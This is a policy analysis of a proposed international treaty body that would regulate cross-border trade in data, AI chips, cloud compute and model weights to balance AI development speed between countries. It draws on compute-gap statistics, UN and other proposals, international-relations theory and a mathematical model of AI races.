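# An International Body to Regulate Trade in Data and Computing Power and Balance the Speed of AI Development Between Countries

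## What is being proposed

The proposal is for countries to create an international body that would set the rules for selling or sending large datasets, artificial intelligence (AI) chips, cloud computing and trained AI models across borders. Countries would establish it by treaty and give it legal powers over these exchanges. Its purpose would be to balance how fast countries develop AI, so that a few do not pull far ahead of the rest. It could guarantee every member country a minimum of access to data, computing power or models (a floor), and it could limit how much computing power a country uses or how fast that use grows (a cap).

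The proposal distinguishes two groups of countries. Leading countries, mainly the United States and China in 2026, have companies or governments that can train models at or near the frontier, meaning the most capable models that exist. Following countries depend on others for advanced chips, models, or both. The development gap is the distance between the two groups.

Suppose a chip maker has an order for 500,000 chips from an American cloud company and another for 2,000 from a group of Kenyan universities. Today, price, contacts and national law determine who gets chips and when. Under the proposal, common rules would also affect that decision. The Kenyan universities might have a right to a place in the queue, or the American company's order might use up part of a national allowance.

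### How data and compute become a model

The kind of AI model behind a chatbot is stored as a file of numbers, called model weights, which start out random. During training, a computer takes a stretch of text from the dataset, uses the weights to predict the next piece of a word, and compares the prediction with the actual text. It then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words.

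The dataset supplies the examples and the chips supply the arithmetic. A common rule of thumb connects the two:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of word pieces in the training data, and C is the number of arithmetic operations training takes. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion word pieces takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need roughly 475 years to do this, while ten thousand of them would need two and a half weeks.

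Computing power, or compute, matters so much to the proposal because the number of chips a country has limits how quickly it can train a model. A country may have good engineers and plenty of text, but with a hundred chips it would need almost five years to train a model that a richer rival could train within a month. Running a finished model also takes chips, since every answer requires computation. Adapting an existing model, as when a hospital network retrains one on its own scans, costs a small fraction of the original training, so a specialised dataset can be valuable even to a country that cannot build a large model from scratch.

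Chips, cloud computing, datasets and model weights cross borders in different ways. Chips are physical goods that pass through customs. With cloud computing, the chips stay where they are, and a customer in another country sends instructions and receives results. Datasets and model weights are files. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it, and nobody can recall a copy once someone else has it.

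### Export controls, forums and treaty bodies

So far, governments have mostly regulated this trade individually. Their main tool is the export control, a national rule that bans the sale of specified goods, services or technology abroad or requires a licence for it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out what international bodies might do about AI. Under "control inputs", it lists only one kind of existing effort, the American, Japanese and Dutch controls that keep certain AI chips and chipmaking machines from China.

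Aaronson points out in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* that a country able to limit access to funds, data or fast computing might slow its competitors down. She adds that this could break the trade norm of non-discrimination, under which a country should treat its trading partners alike. The proposed body would also limit access, but to narrow a country's lead, whereas export controls usually protect one. Aaronson's objection would still apply, because a rule that treats countries differently according to how advanced they are discriminates by design. The treaty would have to explicitly allow this. The World Trade Organization (WTO) offers some precedent in its provisions for "special and differential treatment" of developing countries.

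*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) defines an intergovernmental organisation by three features. An agreement under international law creates it; it has at least three members (sometimes two), typically states; and at least one of its organs has a will distinct from that of its members. A non-governmental organisation exists under a country's national law and has members that are not states. Informal clubs of governments, such as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, rest on shared expectations and have little permanent structure.

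The independent organ is the important part for a trade regulator because it lets the organisation rule against one of its participants, whereas a forum can only announce what its participants already agree on.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith also borrow a test from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal for how "hard" a piece of international law is. The criteria are how precise the rule is, whether it is binding, and whether a third party interprets and applies it. For example, a rule might bar members from exporting more than a stated number of chips a year to any country above a compute ceiling. The rule is precise because it contains a number, and it is binding if members have ratified it as a treaty. If a panel, rather than the exporting government, decides whether a shipment broke the rule, members have delegated authority to a third party. A summit declaration in favour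 of "fair access to compute" would be soft by all three criteria.

By these criteria, the proposed body seems to need hard law, since the rewards for cheating would be large and breaches difficult to spot. But the criteria also give reasons against hard law. States choose it where they broadly agree, it adapts badly when circumstances change as fast as they do in AI, and it limits states' sovereignty. For these reasons, Erdélyi and Goldsmith's own plan, an International Artificial Intelligence Organization, would begin with non-binding guidance.

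### Four proposals it resembles

Most writing on international AI institutions does not propose a body to balance the speed of AI development between countries. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts forty-nine proposals into seven models by function, from scientific panels to the distribution of benefits, and none of the seven is about balancing speed. Four kinds of body are similar enough to be confused with one that would do this, but they would have quite different effects on the development gap.

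A safety inspectorate would check that developers keep dangerous systems under control. Its usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. OpenAI head Sam Altman and others have proposed such an authority for superintelligence, with the power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. If every laboratory passed inspection, the leader would stay as far ahead as before. Its lead might even grow, because compliance costs burden a small newcomer more than a large company.

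*International AI Institutions* describes a safety plan from Robert Trager and colleagues that uses trade barriers as a penalty. An international organisation would certify that countries meet common oversight standards, and states would raise barriers against countries that lack a certificate or whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified places. Because the plan's goal is safety, it would not limit how far ahead a country with excellent rules could get.

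A "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics centre, would be a shared research laboratory. The open-source group LAION has called for an international computing facility with at least 100,000 advanced AI processors. Member countries could use whatever the project produced, which would narrow the gap between them as long as the shared models kept up with private ones. Andrea Miotti proposes a much more drastic version, in which a consortium would run the only advanced AI facility in the world, with a moratorium on large systems everywhere else. That would end the race between countries because they would no longer develop advanced AI separately, and the argument about fairness would then be over who runs the facility.

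A development fund pays for chips, training and data in places that lack them. It does not slow the leading countries, so the gap shrinks only if the money helps following countries advance faster than the leaders. Ho and colleagues describe a similar idea, a public-private "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would supply underserved societies with advanced models. They argue that access alone is not enough, because people also need education, infrastructure and local businesses that can use the technology, and that wide distribution could spread dangerous capabilities. Both problems apply just as much to a trade regulator that sends chips or model weights to following countries.

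A global halt would set the same limit for every country. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a moratorium on dangerous AI development. It builds on an earlier proposal to stop work above a certain amount of compute until experts and policymakers are confident that it is safe. This might do more than a fund to close the gap between countries, because those below the limit could keep advancing while the leaders paused. But that would be a side effect, and the leaders could pull away again once the halt ended. A cap meant to balance the speed of development would have to depend on how advanced a country's AI is, or on how fast it is progressing.

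Both kinds of limit require measurement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several international schemes, among them a "Global Compute Pause Button" with caps on operations, offline licences and chip registries. All were still concepts or in early negotiation. They depend on tools that are not yet good enough for governance, such as on-chip compute meters and cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules. The proposed body would need such tools to enforce a cap. It could probably start on a floor without them, because a country that wants its share has an incentive to report what it received.

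Ho and colleagues give another reason to think the combination is unusual. In their scheme, control over inputs such as models, compute and data helps to manage rivalry between states and may help with safety, but it does not spread beneficial technology, which they assign to a separate function, distributing access. A body that balances the speed of AI development between countries would have to perform both functions at once, withholding chips from some members while delivering them to others.

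### Where the parts come from

No published text proposes a single institution that would set trade rules for data and computing power, have binding powers, and balance the speed of AI development between countries. Texts published since 2017 propose these parts separately.

The cognitive scientist Chidambaram (2017) gave an early warning, in *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence*, that AI might produce greater imbalances as the major economies competed to be first, and that poorer nations in particular might fall behind. He proposed a single regulator under the United Nations (UN). Every AI laboratory and company would register with it and disclose its facilities, staff and research aims. A laboratory whose new method surpassed human intelligence, even in a narrow field, would report it to the regulator and could publish only after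 independent teams had weighed the benefits and risks. Chidambaram accepted that this might look like slowing technology down and thought it was worthwhile, but he also said that the regulator should not hold up progress for long.

His plan includes a concern for countries left behind, a global regulator, and some power over the pace of AI development, but nothing on trade in data or compute. The approval rule would apply equally to laboratories in poor countries and in California. An "AI tax" on companies would compensate for lost jobs, but countries behind in AI would have no special claim to the revenue.

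His argument about money is the weakest part. He reasoned that federal governments hold together because their budgets exceed those of their member states, so the UN would need to be at least as rich as the richest country. He saw Britain's departure from the European Union as confirmation, but twenty-seven other countries stayed in the union with the same modest common budget. He was more realistic elsewhere, conceding that any single nation could easily overthrow strong UN rules and that AI differs from nuclear weapons because anyone can copy and alter source code quickly. He proposed soft law as a fallback.

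Help for following countries takes a more practical form in the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an advisory body of experts that the Secretary-General formed in October 2023. Three of its seven recommendations bear on the gap:

- A capacity development network would link UN-affiliated centres that offer trainers, compute and training data to researchers and social entrepreneurs.
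- A global fund would collect money and contributions in kind, such as computing time, from governments and companies, and pass them on to developers in countries that cannot pay for their own.
- A global data framework would set common standards for where training data comes from and how developers use it. It would also promote data trusts, marketplaces for anonymised data, and model agreements for access across borders.

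The advisers deliberately kept their ambitions for the fund low. It is meant to "put a floor under the AI divide", and they thought it unrealistic to promise compute "that even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to acquire". They found that none of the top hundred computing clusters that could train large models was in a developing country, though they call this a proxy because most of those clusters have no graphics processors and are of limited use for advanced AI. They also asked experts to rate what holds poorer countries back. The roughly seventy who answered rated weak infrastructure and lack of compute highest, closely followed by the difficulty of training and keeping skilled people, which no rule about chip sales would fix.

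The advisory body's plan supplies the floor and some initial rules for data exchange, but it lacks the cap because nothing in it would limit a leading country. The fund would depend on contributions, and the data framework would create no new rights over data. A small office in the UN Secretariat would coordinate the scheme. The advisory body left room for stronger measures, saying that AI might one day require monitoring, verification and enforcement.

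In a later report that discusses the fund, the United Nations warned that countries without support risk becoming mere consumers of AI designed elsewhere, or providers of resources for it. The risk of becoming a provider matters for any rule on trade in datasets, because a country could export its data freely and then pay to use AI that others trained on it.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) comes closest to the whole idea. The conference is an international organisation based in China. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project, and many contributors came from Chinese institutes and companies, including Alibaba and Tencent.

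Two of the conference's recommendations would affect trade. The first is a "controllable and secure" multilateral mechanism for sharing and transferring technology, through which algorithms, compute and data would flow in an orderly way to countries that came late to AI. The conference argues, in part, that core AI equipment such as graphics processors is often 10 to 30 times as expensive, relative to income per head, for African countries as for developed ones. The second recommendation, made for safety, is a set of transparent international rules on compute, data and open-source algorithms to stop misuse at the source. These rules would restrict trade, while the sharing mechanism would open it. An appendix lists both fair access and the prevention of misuse as goals, but the conference does not explain which would take priority when both apply to the same shipment of chips.

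The conference's proposal goes further than the UN advisers' on legal force. Its platform under the UN would have "necessary implementation and oversight authority", and conventions could gradually create duties for member states. Some of this clearly serves China's interests, since the conference objects to export controls and "technological blockades", and China is the main target of the chip controls. That does not make the proposals wrong, but the US government would read them with those interests in mind. The World Data Organization and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated, both date from 2026 and cover related issues.

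The conference proposes no target or cap for the speed of AI development in ordinary times. It gives no figure for how far ahead a country may be, and it does not say who would decide. It does want late starters to "leapfrog", and it would let countries act together to suspend hazardous research when a catastrophe threatens.

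## The coexistence problem between leading and following countries

The proposal responds to a worry that countries will find it hard to live together peacefully if a few of them develop AI much faster than the rest. The argument assumes that the gap between leading and following countries is large and tends to widen, that a wide gap makes coercion or conflict more likely, and that narrowing the gap would reduce that danger. Figures on chips and money support the claim that the gap is large, but figures on the quality of the models people can use support it much less. The claim that a narrower gap is safer is the weakest, since an established theory of war and a well-known mathematical model of AI races both suggest that close rivals can be more dangerous than unequal ones.

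### How large the gap is

Most of the comparative figures come from the research group Epoch AI and Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries. The other rows below come from Stanford HAI's yearly index, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

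| Measure | United States | China | Another country, for comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of AI compute added since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | – |
| Notable AI models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea, 5 |
| Private investment in AI in 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | United Kingdom, $5.9 billion |
| Data centres in 2025 | 5,427 | 449 | Germany, 529 |

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The data centre row counts buildings of any size, which is why Germany ranks above China. Epoch AI's staff choose the "notable" models by hand, so that row is not a complete count. The investment row leaves out state money. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, which averages less than $8 billion a year. The later years probably received more than the average, but adding the state money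 would still not bring China close to the American total.

The chip figures are also incomplete, because customs declarations don't reliably record smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power based on Nvidia's 2023 H100 chip, reached China illegally through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI compute China has. Even the highest estimate is less than a tenth of the world total, which Stanford HAI puts at 17.1 million.

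Whether the gap is growing depends on the measure. The sharpest change is in private AI investment, which rose by 160% in the United States, 32% in China and 7% in Europe between 2024 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The American total went from about 12 times the Chinese total to 23 times. Ownership of chips has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025.

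National shares of compute look steadier. In Epoch AI's survey of large chip clusters, the United States had about three quarters of total performance in May 2025 and China had 15%, which is fairly close to the newer customs figures, though the methods differ. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for European policymakers, assumes that China's share will rise from about 11% to 15% by 2031, when Europe will have 5% and all other countries except the United States will have 11%. That would leave the United States with nearly 70%, roughly its current share.

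Even if each country's share of AI chip purchases stays the same, the gap in computing power between leading and following countries widens because total sales are growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If one country buys 70 units of compute a quarter and another buys 5, the difference is 65 units. After three years at that growth rate, they would be buying 1,120 and 80 units a quarter, a difference of 1,040.

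A lead in AI may also generate income that helps to maintain it. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's trade and development agency, describes how companies turn data into income, which lets them collect more data. Sales of AI services similarly help to pay for the next generation of chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. It also expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. For China's share to rise as Europe 2031 assumes, Chinese companies would probably need foreign memory, foreign chips or a faster way to make their own.

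### Countries that host chips and countries that rent them

A country without advanced chips can rent time on chips in another country. For *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins checked the websites of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, in October 2023 to find out which countries host the chips and which rent them. They listed every "cloud region", a group of linked data centres near a named city, and noted which Nvidia chips a customer could rent there.

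"Compute North vs. Compute South" sorts countries into three groups by the AI chips in their public clouds. The "Compute North" hosts chips good enough to train advanced models. The "Compute South" hosts older chips, more useful for running finished models than training new ones. The "Compute Desert", which includes most countries, hosts none. Only 30 countries had AI chips in the public cloud. South Africa was the only African host, with one cloud region offering a type of chip launched in 2017. China had more cloud regions with AI chips than the United States, 27 against 22, but most of them offered only that same 2017 type. Nine regions offered the H100, then the newest chip, with eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

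The census counted cloud regions rather than the chips in each one, and it left out Google's own AI chips and the private clusters of companies such as Meta. The experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed thought that counting chips would make the American lead look larger. *So much for data sovereignty*, an article in the trade publication ITPro, reports that a later Oxford census found AI chips in 132 cloud regions in 33 countries, 24 of which could train models. The two censuses may not cover the same chips and companies, but the number of host countries had clearly not grown much.

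Export controls explain why China lacked the newest chips in 2023, but not why Japan, Switzerland and Brazil also had older chips. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that new chips reach Nvidia's home market first, and that early American demand and economies of scale then kept the business there. If they are right, ordinary commerce produces much of the gap, which would persist even if every government dropped its controls.

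The location of a data centre matters because the host government can enforce its laws there. It can send inspectors, demand records or order the operator to refuse a customer. A government whose researchers rent chips abroad can pass the same laws, but it needs the host's help to enforce them. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) points out that hosts also have priority access to the chips and can tax their use.

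A country does not fully control the data centres it hosts, though. American and Chinese laws can compel companies from those countries to hand over data they store abroad, so the American and German governments may both have power over an American-owned data centre in Frankfurt. Britain has chips, universities and one of the world's larger AI industries, but its intelligence agencies GCHQ and MI5 reportedly store secret data on Amazon's platform, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics*.

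### Evidence that followers can keep up

The gap in what models can do looks much smaller than the gap in chips. As of March 2026 the top American model led by 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had briefly matched the American leader in February 2025. China got this close with roughly a seventh of the American compute.

DeepSeek-R1 is also an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the frontier. A hospital in Lima can therefore run a model that would have been among the best in the world not long ago, without building it or asking an American company for access.

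Costs have fallen too. The 2025 edition of the Stanford index found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, dropped from $20 to 7 cents per million word pieces between November 2022 and October 2024. Some small models also do surprisingly well. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, which has nearly ninety times fewer weights than xAI's Grok 4, achieves comparable results on several tests because its training data was carefully selected. But the gap is wide on at least one of those tests, a mathematics exam for American high school students, where the index's own chart gives OLMo 3 about 78% and Grok 4 about 93%.

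Countries that build few AI models can still use AI heavily. According to Stanford HAI, 61% of people in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates use generative AI, while the United States ranks 24th in the world with 28%. But use rises strongly with income per head, so these examples give little reason to expect similar use in a poor country such as Chad.

Chips still matter, even though a country with a tenth of the leader's chips can almost match its scores. One reason is that a follower can learn from what the leader has already shown to work. This takes fewer resources than discovering it independently, but it may depend on the leader's willingness to publish. Another reason is that running a free model still takes chips. Irwin and colleagues draw on the idea of "agentic inequality", which covers differences in whether people have AI agents, how good those agents are and how many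 they can run. Open weights help with quality, but a country with a hundredth of the chips can run only about a hundredth as many copies of the same model. That difference matters more as companies and governments begin to use agents by the thousand.

### Why a wide gap might be hard to live with

Countries already live with large technological gaps. Only a few can build large airliners, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Few people expect the gap in airliners to cause a war. Those who think AI is different give four main reasons, which concern different pairs of countries.

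Dependence on a supplier is the most concrete of these problems. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a supplier can deny people access to AI chips much more easily than to data, algorithms or trained models. If a country's tax office, hospitals and army all came to rely on a rented model, moving to another supplier might take years. The supplier's government could then win concessions on issues such as fishing rights or a UN vote just by hinting that the service might stop. Small countries have little to bargain with because, as UNCTAD observes, technology companies have less need for good relations with them than with large markets.

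A written rule does not help much here. *Programmable Sovereignty*, from the Portulans Institute, argues that whoever controls the compute can disregard rules when they matter most, unless the other side has some capacity to fall back on. The "sovereign AI" packages that Nvidia, Microsoft and others sell to governments do not necessarily solve the problem either. Stanford HAI's survey of them, *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, found that they increase local control but often rearrange dependence rather than remove it.

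Leading countries also depend on others. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, including the American designs, and Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in chip supplies. Cutting off a customer also gives it a reason to do without the supplier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei became the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, after Washington tightened controls on one Nvidia chip and official exports paused. The World Internet Conference objects to such controls more broadly, arguing that a zero-sum mindset makes countries less willing to cooperate against risks that threaten all of them.

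A modest fallback would cure dependence. Programmable Sovereignty proposes pooled compute for countries outside the two leaders, enough to make dependence reversible but far short of self-sufficiency. A country with enough chips to keep its hospitals running for a year is hard to blackmail, even if the United States has a thousand times as many.

Military advantage is a concern mainly among the leading countries, and armed forces keep most of the evidence secret. A country whose model finds flaws in widely used software months before anyone else's could repair its own systems and save the flaws for use against its rivals. AI can also help to pick targets, steer drones and design weapons. The military advantage from these uses depends on how quickly armed forces adopt them, which may matter more than who has the best model. Rivals also find such a lead hard to judge, because satellite images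 show the size of a data centre but not the ability of the models inside. A cautious government may therefore assume the worst.

A decisive military advantage does not automatically lead to war. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not attack the Soviet Union. But the American monopoly gave Stalin a strong reason to build nuclear weapons as fast as possible.

Loss of industries affects poorer countries most. Low wages help many of them sell services such as call centres and bookkeeping, and UNCTAD warns that AI could undermine this advantage. If an American model replaces a Filipino call centre, the Philippines loses the wages and the taxes on them, while the income goes to a company abroad. Irwin and colleagues add that such companies can shift profits to low-tax countries. They propose that the country where the customer lives tax each unit of text a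 model processes. This would give following countries some of the income without changing how fast anyone develops AI.

The argument that losing industries will lead to conflict between states is weak. Rich and poor countries have coexisted with enormous differences in income for two centuries, and poor ones rarely attack rich ones for that reason. Debt, migration and political unrest at home are more likely results. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* warns that countries that fail to adopt AI at scale could lose competitiveness and eventually some of their sovereignty, but this warning is about using AI, which a country can do well without building its own.

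The greatest danger is that one side strikes first. A follower that expects the leader to become unbeatable has a reason to act while it still can. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI, beginning with cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres, and that fear of sabotage could deter such bids. The leader may also be tempted to strike. In 1981 Israel was far ahead of Iraq in nuclear technology, but it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it had started up because Iraq might close the gap.

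Countries such as Kenya, Peru and the Philippines face dependence and lost industries, and guaranteed minimum access to compute, or a share of the income, would do much to relieve these problems. Military advantage and first strikes are problems between the United States and China. Whether the leader slows down matters much only for those two, and it is far from obvious that equality between them would be safer.

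### Does parity keep the peace?

Balance-of-power theory offers the best support for the proposal. In the version Hans Morgenthau made famous in *Politics Among Nations* (1948), states restrain each other when none is strong enough to dominate. A government attacks if it expects to win without unbearable losses, and neither of two equally strong states can expect that. When one state grows too strong, the others arm themselves or form alliances until the balance returns. By this reasoning, a body that reduced the leading country's advantage in AI would achieve by agreement what rivals would otherwise try to achieve through an arms race.

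Power-transition theory reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. A. F. K. Organski, who proposed it in *World Politics* (1958), saw international politics as a hierarchy in which the strongest state sets most of the rules and weaker ones put up with them because a challenge would be hopeless. War becomes likely when a challenger that dislikes the rules becomes about as powerful as the leader, because both sides can then imagine winning. In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler compared the power of the major states before the great wars since the late nineteenth century and found that these wars came when a challenger was overtaking the leader. Germany's rise before 1914 is the usual example.

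James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why even sensible governments might fight in such a situation. For example, a leading country might have an 80% chance of winning a war today, but only a 50% chance in five years, once its rival has caught up. The rival could promise never to ask for more than it has now, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it was strong enough to break it. The leading country may therefore prefer to fight now.

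The two theories conflict less than it seems, since Morgenthau's is mostly about how power is distributed and Organski's is mostly about what happens while that distribution changes. Two states that have been equal for decades may be quite safe, but the years in which they become equal may still be dangerous. This is a problem for the proposal, because the body would narrow the gap between the United States and China and so lead them through the kind of transition that Organski feared before they reached the balance that Morgenthau recommended.

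In Organski's theory, the risk of war also depends on whether the challenger is content with the rules, so the proposed body could still reduce that risk. The American economy overtook the British one in the late nineteenth century without a war between the two countries. If China helped to write the body's rules and got a guaranteed share of chips under them, it might have less reason to overturn them. A treaty could also help with Fearon's problem by making promises about the future harder to break. But it would have to bind the challenger after it had become strong, and international organisations are weakest when a great power decides to leave.

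Neither theory has been a reliable guide to particular wars, and there are too few great-power wars to settle the matter with statistics. Scholars in both traditions usually measure power by population, output and armed forces, and AI would be only one part of a country's power. The United States and China also have nuclear weapons, which make a deliberate attack extremely dangerous for the attacker, whichever country has more chips.

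### A model in which close races are more dangerous

A different objection concerns accidents. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which teams, which can be companies or countries, race to develop the first very powerful AI.

1. Each team has a level of skill, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
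3. A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works properly with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is equally bad for all the teams.
5. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

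Skimping on precautions therefore makes any team more likely to win the race, but also makes the AI it builds more likely to go wrong.

Take the case in which all the teams know each other's skill, and call the leader's advantage over the runner-up Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by going lower than s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of just under s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect s × (1 − e). The runner-up gives up when letting the leader win pays at least as well:

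s × (1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to

s ≤ Δ / e

The highest safety level at which the leader still wins is thus Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1. With full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is ahead by 0.8 takes precautions of 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20%. If its advantage shrinks to 0.2, it still wins, but only by cutting its precautions to 0.2, which raises the risk to 80%.

The risk falls as enmity falls. With the same small advantage of 0.2, lowering enmity (e) from 1 to 0.25 brings the risk back down to 20%. If a body that balances speeds halves the leader's advantage, it must therefore also halve the enmity between the two countries, or the risk goes up.

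The number of teams also affects the risk. When no team knows any team's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(e × n), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams. With full enmity (e = 1) and a μ of 2, two teams take every precaution and there is no risk. With five teams the risk is 60%, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking fewer precautions. Extra teams also raise the risk when every team knows every team's skill, because the top two of five teams are likely to be closer in skill than two teams competing alone.

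Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information can increase the risk. For two teams with full enmity and a μ of 2, the risk is zero when nobody knows any team's skill, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when everybody knows everything. Teams take more risks when they know they are weak, as do leaders who know that a rival is close. When enmity is low and skill matters little, the order of the second and third cases can change, but complete ignorance is always safest. This is a problem for an institution that would need to know how much compute each country has, because a public register of chips would let the leader see how close its rival was.

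### Replies to the race model

In practice, precautions do not always slow a team down. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, one commenter replied that developers need at least some kinds of safety for their systems to work in the real world. For example, a company cannot sell an agent that deletes its customers' files. This objection makes the model less convincing for everyday faults, which customers notice and punish. It applies less to rare catastrophes, because a cheaper and riskier system can appear to work well until it fails.

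The model also assumes that coming first decides everything. So far, AI development has been a series of releases in which the runner-up catches up within months and still makes money. If second place is worth having, teams have less reason to take risks to come first. The assumption becomes more plausible if AI begins to speed up its own development, since a small lead could then quickly become permanent.

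A third doubt is whether a leader with a comfortable advantage would use it to improve safety. In the model it does, because a team that is sure to win has no other use for its lead. A real government or company might use the time to go even faster, earn more, or put pressure on other countries. The model counts only disasters, so a world in which one country builds a perfectly safe AI and uses it to dominate everyone else counts as a complete success. Much of the fear about coexistence is about that outcome. *Racing to the Precipice* shows that a narrower gap may lead to more accidents, but its model cannot be used to judge whether that added risk is worth accepting.

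Armstrong and colleagues describe their model as a simplification that leaves out, among other things, different levels of enmity between different teams and uncertainty about who is ahead. They recommend building trust between nations, sharing technologies, merging teams into joint projects, and agreeing to take more precautions than competition alone would allow. They do not conclude that one country should get far ahead. An international body could organise several of these measures. The commenter on LessWrong suggested adding a government regulator to the model. If an inspector made every team keep to a safety level of at least 0.9, the risk of disaster could not exceed 10%, however close the race was. A cap on the leader is therefore much safer with enforced safety standards than without them.

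When all competitors know each other's positions, the only gap that affects the risk in the model is the one between the leader and the runner-up. Capping American compute or giving China extra chips would narrow the American lead over China, while sending 2,000 chips to Kenyan universities would not change it.

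## What balanced development speed could mean

No existing proposal defines balance in numbers, but a treaty would have to. The word could refer to at least five different goals:

- Equal capability: the best models in every country can do the same things.
- Equal growth rates: AI in every country improves by the same percentage each year.
- A bounded time lag: a following country reaches the leader's present level within an agreed number of years.
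- A floor: every country gets its guaranteed minimum, however far ahead the leader is.
- A cap: the leading country keeps to a limit on its compute or on how fast that grows.

### How the goals conflict

Suppose a leading country uses 10²⁷ operations to train its best model, a following country uses 10²⁵, and the leader's figure grows fourfold a year. These numbers are illustrative, and for now training compute stands in for AI development as a whole.

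If the follower also grows fourfold, the growth rates are equal. The leader then uses 100 times as much compute as the follower in every later year too. The lag, meaning the time since the leader was where the follower is now, also stays the same:

lag = log(ratio) / log(leader's yearly growth) = log 100 / log 4 ≈ 3.3 years

But the absolute difference quadruples every year, from about 10²⁷ operations today to about 10³⁰ in five years. A government that measured the gap as a ratio could truthfully report that it had not changed, while one that measured the absolute difference could truthfully report that it had grown a thousandfold.

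To catch up in T years, the follower has to grow faster than the leader:

follower's yearly growth = leader's yearly growth × ratio^(1/T)

For five years, this comes to 4 × 100^(1/5), or about tenfold a year. World sales of AI chips grow only about two and a half times a year, so a country whose chip purchases grew tenfold a year would quadruple its share of the world's supply each year. If it started with 1%, it would need the entire supply during the fourth year. It could delay this only briefly by using more of its chips for a single training run.

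Slowing the leader makes catching up much easier. If a cap held the leader to doubling each year, the follower could catch up in five years by growing fivefold a year, or in 6.6 years by continuing to grow fourfold a year. The table gives the results after five years.

| Leader's yearly growth | Follower's yearly growth | Ratio after five years | Lag after five years | Leader's compute after five years |
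| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4× | 4× | 100 | 3.3 years | 10³⁰ |
| 4× | 10× | 1 | almost none | 10³⁰ |
| 2× | 5× | 1 | almost none | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| 2× | 4× | 3 | 1.6 years | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| 2× | 2× | 100 | 5.8 years | 3 × 10²⁸ |

If both countries slow to doubling each year, their growth rates are still equal, but the lag eventually grows to 6.6 years because the follower needs twice as long to grow by the same factor. If both speed up to tenfold growth, the lag shrinks to two years. A treaty that limited only the lag would therefore favour a faster race, which people who want peaceful coexistence are unlikely to want.

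The absolute difference can also be misleading. If the leader doubles every year and the follower quadruples, the difference keeps growing until one year before the follower catches up.

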